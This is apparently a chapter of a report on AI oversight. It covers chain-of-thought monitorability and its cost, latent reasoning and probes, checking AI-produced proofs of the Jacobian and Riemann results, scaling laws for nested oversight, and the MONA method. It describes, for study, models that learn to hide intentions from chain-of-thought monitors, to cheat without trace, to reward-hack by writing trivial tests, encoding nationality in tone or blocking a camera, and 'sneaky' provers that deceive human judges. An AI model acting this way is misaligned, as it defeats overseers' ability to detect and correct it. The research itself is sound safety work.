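If models reason more in private as they become larger, a developer could instead use a smaller model with a longer chain of thought. According to Инк, OpenAI's earlier research found that such a model can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain of thought. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, and this extra computing power is one form of the monitorability tax. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studied how monitorability changes with the size of the initial training, reinforcement learning and the amount of computing a model uses to answer.

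Suppose a large model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens for 10 cents. A smaller model costs 2 cents per 1,000 tokens but needs 8,000 of them, for a total of 16 cents. The tax is then 6 cents per problem, or 60%, which comes to $60,000 a day for a company that handles a million such problems daily. The smaller model may also take longer, because it has to write its 8,000 tokens one after another. These figures are invented, but a company facing a tax like this might decline to pay it even if the smaller model were just as capable.

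The finding shows that models can reach some levels of performance with more readable reasoning, but not that they can reach the highest level this way. A large model that also reasons at length may solve problems that the smaller one could not solve with any number of tokens, perhaps because it has learned facts or techniques that the smaller one hasn't. If so, insisting on the smaller model would mean giving up those solutions.

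Developers may be able to reduce the tax through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is highly informative about its output. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, such as training that compressed the reasoning or taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without such damage, the method made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning.

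These experiments are good evidence that some opacity is a side effect of training and that developers can undo it. But a reader may be able to predict an answer from a chain of thought without learning the reasons for it. If a model always wrote "I am going to recommend site B" before recommending site B, readers could predict the recommendation but would not learn why the model preferred that site. Bakker and Anwar did find that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which suggests that the models were doing more than announcing it. It is unclear whether the method would work on a model as capable as Astra.

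### A model that revises a whole page at once

A model can also do more of its work in hidden states without becoming much harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google DeepMind model that starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until it settles, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions, the model passes along its current draft and hidden numbers that can represent several possible words for each position.

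DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the corresponding ordinary model, if people can't read what passes between revisions, but only 1.1 times if they can. The higher figure assumes the maximum of 48 revisions, and the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

The researchers tested which figure is more accurate by removing all the hidden information except the model's most likely words for each position. The model did just as well on coding, maths and science tests when they kept only words with a probability above 3%. More than 85% of those words were guesses at the final text or words closely related to it. The hidden numbers were therefore mostly a draft that people could read. Monitors also learned about as much from DiffusionGemma's finished text as from Gemma 4's in a standard set of tests.

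However, DiffusionGemma sometimes reasons in ways that the finished text doesn't show. When asked to state how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800 and then explain, it first wrote 9, filled in the explanation, and then changed the answer to 8. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but replace certain 3s with the word "Gold". It wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it, so the 3 was visible in the drafts but not in the final text.

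The result is encouraging for this model but is weaker evidence about latent reasoning in general, because DiffusionGemma's design pushes its hidden numbers towards those that represent ordinary words. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, could make the hidden numbers much harder to read. An overseer would also need access to the drafts, which a company might not share with outside evaluators.

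### Monitoring latent reasoning

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared written and latent reasoning more directly. The researchers used four versions of the same small language model, which has about one billion parameters. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two reasoned in latent form. The researchers gave each version questions with and without a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and then tried to tell from its output or internal activity when the hint had changed its answer.

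In maths, the written reasoning helped monitors because when a model had relied on the hint, its answer disagreed with its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it had not. In common-sense questions, the model could usually write a plausible argument for whatever the hint suggested, so reading it gave monitors no advantage.

The best method in most cases was a *probe*, a small program trained to recognise something from a model's hidden states. It worked for both written and latent reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written.

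Their conclusion holds for a narrow case. The researchers had to train the models to rely on hints, and they trained the probes on labelled examples of that behaviour. A probe for reliance on hints can't be used to detect that a model is planning fraud, whereas a person reading a chain of thought might notice the fraud without looking for it. The probes also did worse on a new set of common-sense questions, especially with the latent models, so a developer could not assume that a probe trained on old problems would work on new ones.

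### Translating internal activity into text

A tool that translated hidden states into words would come closer to replacing a chain of thought. The simplest such tool, the *logit lens*, shows which words the model would be most likely to write if it had to turn a hidden state into a token immediately. Engels and colleagues used a version of it to read DiffusionGemma's drafts. When Ferreira and colleagues applied the lens to latent reasoning about maths, it often recovered numbers from the calculation. A monitor trained on these translations did about as well as one that read written reasoning. For common-sense questions, the lens produced mostly short, meaningless fragments.

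In 2026, Anthropic introduced a more ambitious tool called a *natural language autoencoder*. An autoencoder learns to compress information and then reconstruct the original. This one compresses a hidden state into a description in words. If the description is good enough to reconstruct the hidden state, it must contain much of the same information. Unlike a probe, the method doesn't need people to label examples of the behaviour they are looking for.

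But a description can contain the right information without meaning what it appears to mean. If training rewards only accurate reconstruction, the system might learn to use an ordinary word such as "garden" as a code for something unrelated. Sheffield and colleagues therefore do not count text as readable if developers have strongly trained it to carry information about a model's hidden states. The same problem could eventually arise with a written chain of thought, but the translator's only function is to encode hidden states in words.

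Anthropic has become more optimistic about translation and less optimistic about complete explanations of models. In December 2026, its interpretability team said that fully explaining how models work had proved difficult, and that it would concentrate on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team finds translation into text practical enough to use in some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, but says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. They can supplement the written trace, and may reveal things a model leaves out of it, but they can't yet replace it.

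### Efficiency or necessity

Every neural network depends to some extent on reasoning that nobody can read. Between two tokens, a language model does an enormous number of calculations in parallel, and opaque serial depth measures only the number of sequential steps. AlphaGo's judgement that the stone at move 37 was well placed came from this kind of calculation. Requiring people to be able to follow every such judgement would mean giving up modern AI. It is still an open question whether a long argument, in which each step depends on the last, also has to be hidden.

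There is no theoretical reason why capability should depend on reasoning people cannot read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite results showing that shallow circuits cannot solve some problems, including a type of planning, if widely accepted conjectures hold. A system that solves these problems must therefore work through many steps in sequence, but it can write down its progress as it goes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want systems to work this way, with long computations in which only short stretches are hidden.

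Experiments so far suggest that the main benefit of latent reasoning is efficiency. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, the model that wrote out its reasoning solved 61.9% of a set of school maths problems. The two latent versions used fewer steps but solved 55.5% and 56.1%, and the version that answered immediately solved 25.5%. On common-sense questions, the latent versions did slightly better than the written one, but the version that answered immediately did best, so latent reasoning was hardly essential for those questions.

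Those models were tiny, and hidden reasoning might be more valuable in large ones. Developers have a reason to let models reason in hidden states, which carry far more information than words. But Engels and colleagues point out that models learn to reason in words so well from human text that it may take a lot of further training to find a better way.

Efficiency can also increase capability. A company with a fixed number of chips can use the computation it saves for a larger model or more attempts at each problem, and may then solve problems it otherwise could not. In that sense, readable reasoning does limit what the company can achieve, just as a higher electricity price would. To show that unreadable reasoning is necessary in a stronger sense, researchers would have to find problems that a looped or latent model can solve and an equally well-trained ordinary model cannot, even with unlimited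 written steps.

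## Whether people can check ideas they could not have found

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. A sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute. If every question people asked an AI were like this, they would rarely need to read its reasoning. Some of the mathematics that AI produced in 2026 comes close, but much of what people want from a very capable AI is harder to check than a theorem.

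### A counterexample that fits in three lines

On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He had found the counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns formulas that turn one point in space into another by adding and multiplying its coordinates. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch or squash the space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, points that start close enough together never end up in the same place. According to the conjecture, points that start far apart never end up in the same place either.

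The counterexample turns a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) into a new point with these coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A reader can see almost at once that the point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The first new coordinate is −1/8 × 13/2 + 9/4 × 1/4, which is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. The other two are 0, so this point also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0).

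The rest of the check is to compute the Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere. This takes more algebra but no ingenuity. The mathematician Terence Tao calls the whole check "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

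Finding the formulas was harder than checking them. The determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant one, and all of them had to cancel out. A general polynomial of degree seven, the highest degree in the formulas, has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks nobody was likely to find the example by brute force.

The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was less impressed. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, he says he would expect AI to be able to do exactly this, because machines can check large numbers of polynomials and people can't. Tao's argument counts against that explanation, since trying one polynomial after another would almost certainly have failed. Blumberg's better point is that a lone counterexample teaches mathematicians very little.

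They learned more from it once they could explain it. Tao explained it the day after the announcement, using the fact that multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Three such pairs give the same cubic with roots 1, 2 and 3, because any of the three roots may belong to the linear expression. But slightly changing one of these pairs always gives a different cubic, because the linear expression's root stays apart from the other two.

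Tao showed by calculation that three ordinary coordinates are enough to describe a suitable collection of these pairs, but he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why this works. So people checked the answer first and understood most of it later. Their explanation is a reconstruction, and Fable may have found the formulas another way.

### Seventeen million lines

Four months later, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. Thirty-five days earlier, Tao had guessed that a proof might come in 2050, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

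Nobody could check this proof by hand. It had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct.

They could do this so quickly because a proof checker doesn't need to understand an argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, does the checking. The kernel starts from a few axioms and accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules of logic from those axioms or from steps already accepted. Claude might have proposed thousands of bad arguments, but a kernel that works properly would have rejected them all.

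But a kernel can have bugs, and someone trying to cheat could look for one. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the two communities guarded against this by running several independent checkers written in different programming languages, since a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. They also converted Alpöge's files into a form that could not run as a program, in case the originals contained malicious code.

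Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of these checks and published a log of them. One checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds and another about 28 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Sutherland also looked for hidden assumptions, because the checkers would also accept a proof that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. He found only Lean's three standard axioms.

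### What people still have to read

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this statement is the one people care about. Suppose someone wanted to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defined a prime as any odd number. The proof would be trivial, because every even number greater than two is 1 plus another odd number. The checker would accept it, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproved.

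People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had done this before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis were added to Mathlib. The statement is that every input where the zeta function equals zero is either a negative even number or a complex number whose real part is one half. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Sutherland also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good way to catch a faulty definition.

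It helped a lot that other people had written the statement first. If an AI writes both the statement and the proof, it can make the proof easier by changing the statement, deliberately or not. If it invents a new theory with hundreds of definitions, people may have a lot to read before they know what it has proved.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for computer programs. When AI writes more code than anyone can review, people would judge the decisions and contracts the code has to satisfy, and machines would check every change against them. These documents are short and rarely change, so people could read them properly. But unlike the Riemann hypothesis, a contract for a hospital's software can leave out something that matters, as the rules for the power grid left out the neighbouring country.

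### Correct but not yet understood

Alpöge did not fully understand his own proof when he released it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he admitted in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge but said a proof and an understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". For most of history, people could check a proof only by following it, so they had little reason to distinguish the two.

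Almost nobody had doubted that the hypothesis was true. Mathematicians wanted a proof to explain why it was true and to give them ideas they could use elsewhere. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the real question in mathematics is "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

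That may change. In interviews recorded before the proof appeared, mathematicians discussed how they would feel about a verified proof that nobody understood. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said such a proof might be badly explained, or too complicated for anyone to get through in a lifetime, according to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. Many mathematicians would work on a badly explained proof, and AI could help them. A proof that was too complicated would make them more confident of the result but change little else.

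So far, the Riemann proof looks more like a badly explained proof. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that within days a team had compressed it to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Alpöge said his code "is full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary.

People could shorten an earlier AI proof even more. In October, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Within weeks, Radziwiłł said he could summarise its argument in half a page, according to *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante. But that proof mostly combined ideas that mathematicians already knew. Alpöge's proof seems completely different at first glance, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan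 Times for *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

People may never understand why a proved result is true. Tao's example in the interviews was the four-colour theorem. Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, which mathematicians proved in 1976 by having a computer check a huge number of cases. They still have no proof that makes clear why four colours are enough.

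For many purposes, people need to know only that a result is true. Hundreds of papers assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on their conclusions without knowing why the hypothesis is true. But people who oversee an AI also want to know what else it could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, thinks the methods behind the proof should carry over to any task with a definite test, including making AI better at building AI. Overseers can't learn from a certificate of correctness whether he is right, so they would have to find out how the system works or test it on other problems.

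### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, was not required to explain its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in its chess play that people did not already have, and then to teach people those ideas.

The researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that distinguished the positions in which AlphaZero followed a particular plan. They counted a pattern as a useful concept only if another program could learn it from examples and human games did not already contain it. They then chose positions that illustrated each concept especially well. Four top grandmasters looked for the best move in some of these positions and studied what AlphaZero would have played, and all four then did better on new positions that illustrated the same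 concepts.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people don't have, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their conclusion is encouraging for people who, like Deutsch, think humans can learn any idea a machine can have.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the players learned at least some things from AlphaZero that they had not worked out in careers spent studying the game. The researchers had already discarded any pattern that another program could not learn, so they tested the ideas most likely to be teachable, and nobody knows what share of AlphaZero's knowledge those ideas make up. Four players is a very small sample, and they might have improved partly because they had practised on similar positions. They also learned from examples, and a player can learn to recognise when a move will work without being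 able to say why.

The chess players also had good reason to trust AlphaZero, because its results had already shown that it played better than they did. People studying another subject might have no such evidence that a machine's unfamiliar ideas were good.

### Judging research before anyone has done it

A research proposal has no final score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which AI safety research proposals are better, as judged by people with experience in the field.

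To get reliable judgements, Baig and colleagues had experienced safety researchers score the proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. They kept only the judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Claude Fable 5 picked the proposal the researchers preferred in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would do so in 77%.

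Fable got about 55 of the 92 pairs right (60%), only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about once in 25 attempts.

The human figure matters more for oversight. Even on pairs that the researchers felt sure about, an expert would disagree with the recorded preference nearly a quarter of the time, and presumably more often on harder pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubts that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If the commenter is right, both might do better with more time.

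The main difficulty, which more time would not remove, is that the test measures agreement with experts rather than whether the research would have succeeded. If a future model had better judgement than any researcher and preferred a proposal that the experts underrated, its choice would be scored as wrong. The commentators who thought move 37 might be a mistake could watch the rest of the game, but nobody has carried out all the projects in these 92 pairs to see which were worth doing.

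*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and judged the proposals they wrote against what human researchers in that area published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents' taste fell well short of the human researchers'. Experts who reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which came from people rated the AI's ideas close to the human ones for presentation but much lower for their chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that resembled no human paper.

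The study takes this to mean that the unusual ideas were weaker, not that people had overlooked them. That is the more likely explanation, because most unusual ideas are bad. But a reviewer who expects an idea to fail is only predicting, and Silver and Sutton object that human raters mark down good ideas that look strange. Settling the question would require testing some of the unusual ideas that the reviewers rejected.

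AI judges can also change their standards when their instructions change. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise unsound research proposals. With an ordinary prompt, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 accepted all the proposals that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound ones but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Llama 3.3 is old and weak by the standards of 2026, so newer models may judge better. But without a reliable set of right answers, a developer would not know which prompt to use.

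### How oversight changes as the gap grows

People who can't judge a strong AI directly might get a weaker, trusted AI to do it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this would work as the difference in ability between the two AIs grows. It treats oversight as a game between the overseer and the system it is watching, and compares their strength using Elo ratings, as in chess.

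If one player is rated *d* points below another, the weaker player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)). This is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% when the gap is 400 points. But general ability doesn't translate directly into skill at oversight. A system may be too weak to play a particular game at all, or so strong that more ability no longer helps. Between these extremes, Engels and colleagues assume that skill at the game rises linearly with general ability. The slope can differ between games and between the two roles, so some games favour the overseer.

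They also studied *nested* oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted system that checks the next. Smaller gaps make each check more reliable, but every check has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and the rules give an overseer an advantage worth 400 points. These invented figures give the following results:

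| Number of checks | Gap at each check | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |

Two checks are best in this example. If the overseer had no advantage, a chain of two checks would succeed only 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a single check. Nesting checks therefore can't fix a form of oversight in which the stronger side already has the advantage.

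Engels and colleagues tested four games. With a gap of 400 points, they estimate that nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding hidden enemies), 10.0% in finding a flaw planted in computer code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fall further when the system being overseen is stronger.

These figures depend on the rules of the games and on models from early 2025, so they don't give the odds of controlling any particular AI. The differences between the games are more informative. A gap that gives the overseer about an even chance in debate gives it only about one chance in ten of finding a hidden flaw. Even a failure rate of nearly one half would be far too high for approving something dangerous. A proof checker's reliability doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Lean's kernel is far less intelligent than Claude, but as long as the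 kernel contains no mistakes, a more intelligent Claude would find it no easier to fool.

### Which fields have a reliable check

Hindustan Times suggests that the problem will be worse outside mathematics, because fields such as medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean. But these fields can test ideas by experiment. If an AI proposed a new alloy for reasons nobody could follow, engineers could still make a sample and measure the force needed to break it. Drugs take longer to test, and a trial may miss rare side effects, but researchers can still see whether patients recover.

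To check an idea they could not have found, people need to be able to say beforehand what would count as success and to observe it before they have to rely on the idea. A formal proof meets both conditions almost perfectly. An alloy meets them well if its users know what stresses it will face. The longer an outcome takes to appear, or the more people disagree about what they want, the more overseers have to rely on judgement, and a system with better judgement than theirs can also mislead them.

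Ideas in AI safety research mostly have to be checked by judgement. Some parts of the field have clear tests, such as counting how many planted acts of sabotage a monitor catches, or proving that a program never sends a message without approval. But researchers most want to know whether a method will keep a system safe when it is cleverer than they are and has a real opportunity to do harm. Tests on weaker systems can't settle this, and Byrnes argues that a capable system that wanted to deceive its developers would behave well during the tests. If the method failed, researchers might find out too late to correct it.

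This is a serious problem for companies that hope to have AI do much of the safety research. Baig and colleagues describe coming up with research ideas and evaluating them as hard to verify. A company could trust an AI researcher's formal proofs and repeat its experiments, but it would have much less reason to trust the AI's opinion about which experiments mattered. People who disagree about a quarter of the clearest cases would not be well placed to correct that opinion.

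Policy advice is even harder to check. Suppose an AI advised a government to adopt a cap on computing power like the one Aguirre proposes. Officials could check the AI's sources and arithmetic, and later whether companies had obeyed the cap. But if ten years passed without a disaster, they would not know whether the cap had prevented one or only delayed useful medicines. They might also disagree about how much delay was worth accepting for a given reduction in risk.

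That last disagreement would remain even if the AI's forecasts were perfect. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* argues that an AI may predict the consequences of a decision better than any engineer and still not be entitled to make it, because the decision trades off things that other people have to answer for. The same applies to government decisions. Officials can use a theorem without knowing why it is true, but to decide whether to follow advice, they need to know what it would sacrifice and for whom, in terms that they and the public can dispute.

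## What restrictions cost, and where oversight can leave room

Developers can test the effects of restricting how a model learns or reasons by training one copy with the restriction and one without it, then comparing the two. Officials considering a cap on computing power, by contrast, have to guess what it would delay.

### An agent that looks one step ahead

Byrnes thinks MONA, a method that trains an agent to look only one step ahead, is too limiting for general intelligence. The method is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. It deals with hacks that take several steps, where an early action makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on three small tasks.

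Suppose an agent in situation *s* can take an action *a*, which earns an immediate reward *r*(*s*, *a*). The two methods favour actions that score highly on different totals:

- **Ordinary training:** *r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of all later rewards
- **MONA:** *r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*)

*A*(*s*, *a*) is an overseer's approval, meaning an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer.

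In one task, a language model read a description of a program, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote the program. It earned points for correct tests and for code that passed them, but not for how thorough the tests were. Suppose, using invented numbers, that easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, while the code earns 1 point on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Under ordinary training, easy tests lead to a total of 2 points and thorough tests to 1.6, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 1 point either way, so the model has no reason to learn to make them easy, even though the overseer never noticed this strategy.

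In the experiment, the model given ordinary training wrote correct but trivial tests, then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model scored lower during training but did better on thorough tests it had never seen.

In another task, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made its decisions from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model stopped mentioning it and signalled it through tone instead. It described one applicant's finances favourably when she was Welsh, but stressed how little money she had to spare when the researchers changed her nationality to English. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing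 the nationality did not affect its behaviour.

The last task was a simple game in which an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

On all three tasks, agents trained with MONA missed out only on reward that the designers had not wanted them to earn. But Farquhar and colleagues chose these tasks because each contained a reward hack. MONA would reduce useful performance on a task where the best plan is legitimate but nobody can see why it works. They say AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because it involved foresight that surprised people. A strange plan that wins at Go is a good plan, because the rules define winning exactly. When the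 reward is imperfect, an overseer often can't tell whether a strange plan that scores well is brilliant or exploits a mistake in the reward.

An overseer can reduce this loss by approving a wider range of steps. The strictest overseer would approve only steps from which they could finish the job themselves. A more generous one would also approve steps that the agent looks able to use well, or would ask a research team for its opinion. But the overseer can't just try each step and reward whatever works. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of the rewritten loan applications on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model then made, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its tone.

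MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The agent still has a reason to make its current action look better than it is, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA yet, because developers could still detect and fix most hacks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face 18 months later, which makes that advice less reassuring.

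### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

A model's solutions can become hard to follow even if it has nothing to hide. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training a language model only for correct answers made its solutions less legible. They countered this with a game that repeats these steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
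2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that fool the verifier.

As the game went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. The helpful prover's accuracy improved, but by less than that of a model trained only for correct answers. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the game had also produced a model that was good at deceiving them.

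*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports, more encouragingly, that training on problems with verifiable answers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, even when that isn't the goal. The findings are compatible because a chain of thought can reveal what a model is doing even if its solution is hard to check. But letting models write at greater length during training could improve their performance while reducing the gain in monitorability. Very hard training problems produced almost no gain, and harder tasks were consistently less monitorable, so the benefit is smallest on the tasks where people would most need help.

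### Reading thoughts without punishing them

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried to improve models' behaviour by penalising bad intentions in their chain of thought. According to ZME Science's *A New Study Reveals AI Is Hiding Its True Intent*, the models cheated less at first, but then learned to cheat without leaving evidence of it in their chain of thought.

If developers don't train a model's reasoning directly, the model isn't penalized for what OpenAI calls "thought crimes". This freedom also helps oversight, because overseers can learn more from reasoning they don't try to control.

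However, leaving the chain of thought out of the reward may not be enough to protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training a model only on its output can still make its reasoning less informative. When a model learns to write safe-looking answers, that behavior may carry over to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. Two countermeasures gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training, so protecting the reasoning doesn't always reduce performance.

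Bakker and Anwar go further and reward a chain of thought for being informative, whether or not what it reveals is good. They leave open whether the gain in monitorability would last through further training, and whether models could keep it while reasoning concisely. If models have to write more to stay informative, developers will have to use more computing power, which is part of the monitorability tax.

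*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a method in which a monitor reads a model's reasoning but not its final answer. Some of the tasks concern *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. The model gets 4 points if it answers wrongly and the monitor predicted this, 0 if the monitor correctly expected no sandbagging, and minus 2 if the monitor was mistaken. It therefore gets more points for failing openly than for succeeding, and no separate reward for accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that nothing in this reward guarantees that the model will stay accurate on other tasks. Developers who used the method would have to make sure that it taught the model to be open in its reasoning without also teaching it to fail.

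The startup Goodfire takes nearly the opposite approach and trains on the model's internal activity. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a test in which models had to solve maths puzzles without opening a file containing the answers. After ordinary training, they opened it almost every time. Goodfire used a probe to recognise signs of cheating inside the model and penalise them, and says this sharply reduces cheating. It has tried the method only on models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones. A larger model might learn to cheat without setting off the probe, much as Baker's models learned to cheat without writing about it. Developers could guard against this by checking the trained model with a different probe that was not used in training.

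### Five kinds of latitude

In these experiments, MONA limits which plans an agent learns, and a penalty on the chain of thought limits what a model writes as it thinks. Neither determines what a finished system is allowed to do. To see what oversight should require, it helps to separate thought, proposals, contained experiments, action on the world, and changes to the system's own training or oversight.

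| Latitude in | What overseers should ask for | Who would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | A trace, which they read but don't reward or punish | Silver and Sutton, who expect better media for thought than human language; Deutsch, if the system is a person with a right to privacy |
| Proposals | A check, plus a trace where the check is incomplete | Bengio and colleagues, who want reasons behind every answer; Yampolskiy, who thinks partial safety is not enough |
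| Contained experiments | A prediction of the worst that could happen, and a check that the containment works | Silver and Sutton, who want agents to learn from the real world; Deutsch, who would call confining a person imprisonment |
| Action on the world | A prediction of the effects, with checks along the way | Deutsch, who would punish crimes afterwards; Aguirre, who would not give a highly capable general system this much autonomy |
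| Changing its own training or oversight | A prediction, a trace and a check, all judged by someone else | Deutsch, who thinks a mind must be able to revise its goals; Gumbau Mezquita, who thinks no check could certify a general system that keeps changing |

The demands become stricter as mistakes become harder to undo. People can throw away a bad proposal, but they may not be able to reverse an action, and a system that has weakened its own oversight may keep them from noticing later mistakes.

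The boundaries can fail. A proposal may include a computer program that runs when someone opens it, and an experiment may escape its container. Opponents of superintelligence can reasonably say that a clever enough system would use a little freedom to gain much more.

### A cheaper way to treat a city's water

Suppose a city asks an AI to find a cheaper way to treat river water. The plant currently adds a chemical that makes dirt clump together, filters out the clumps, and kills germs with chlorine.

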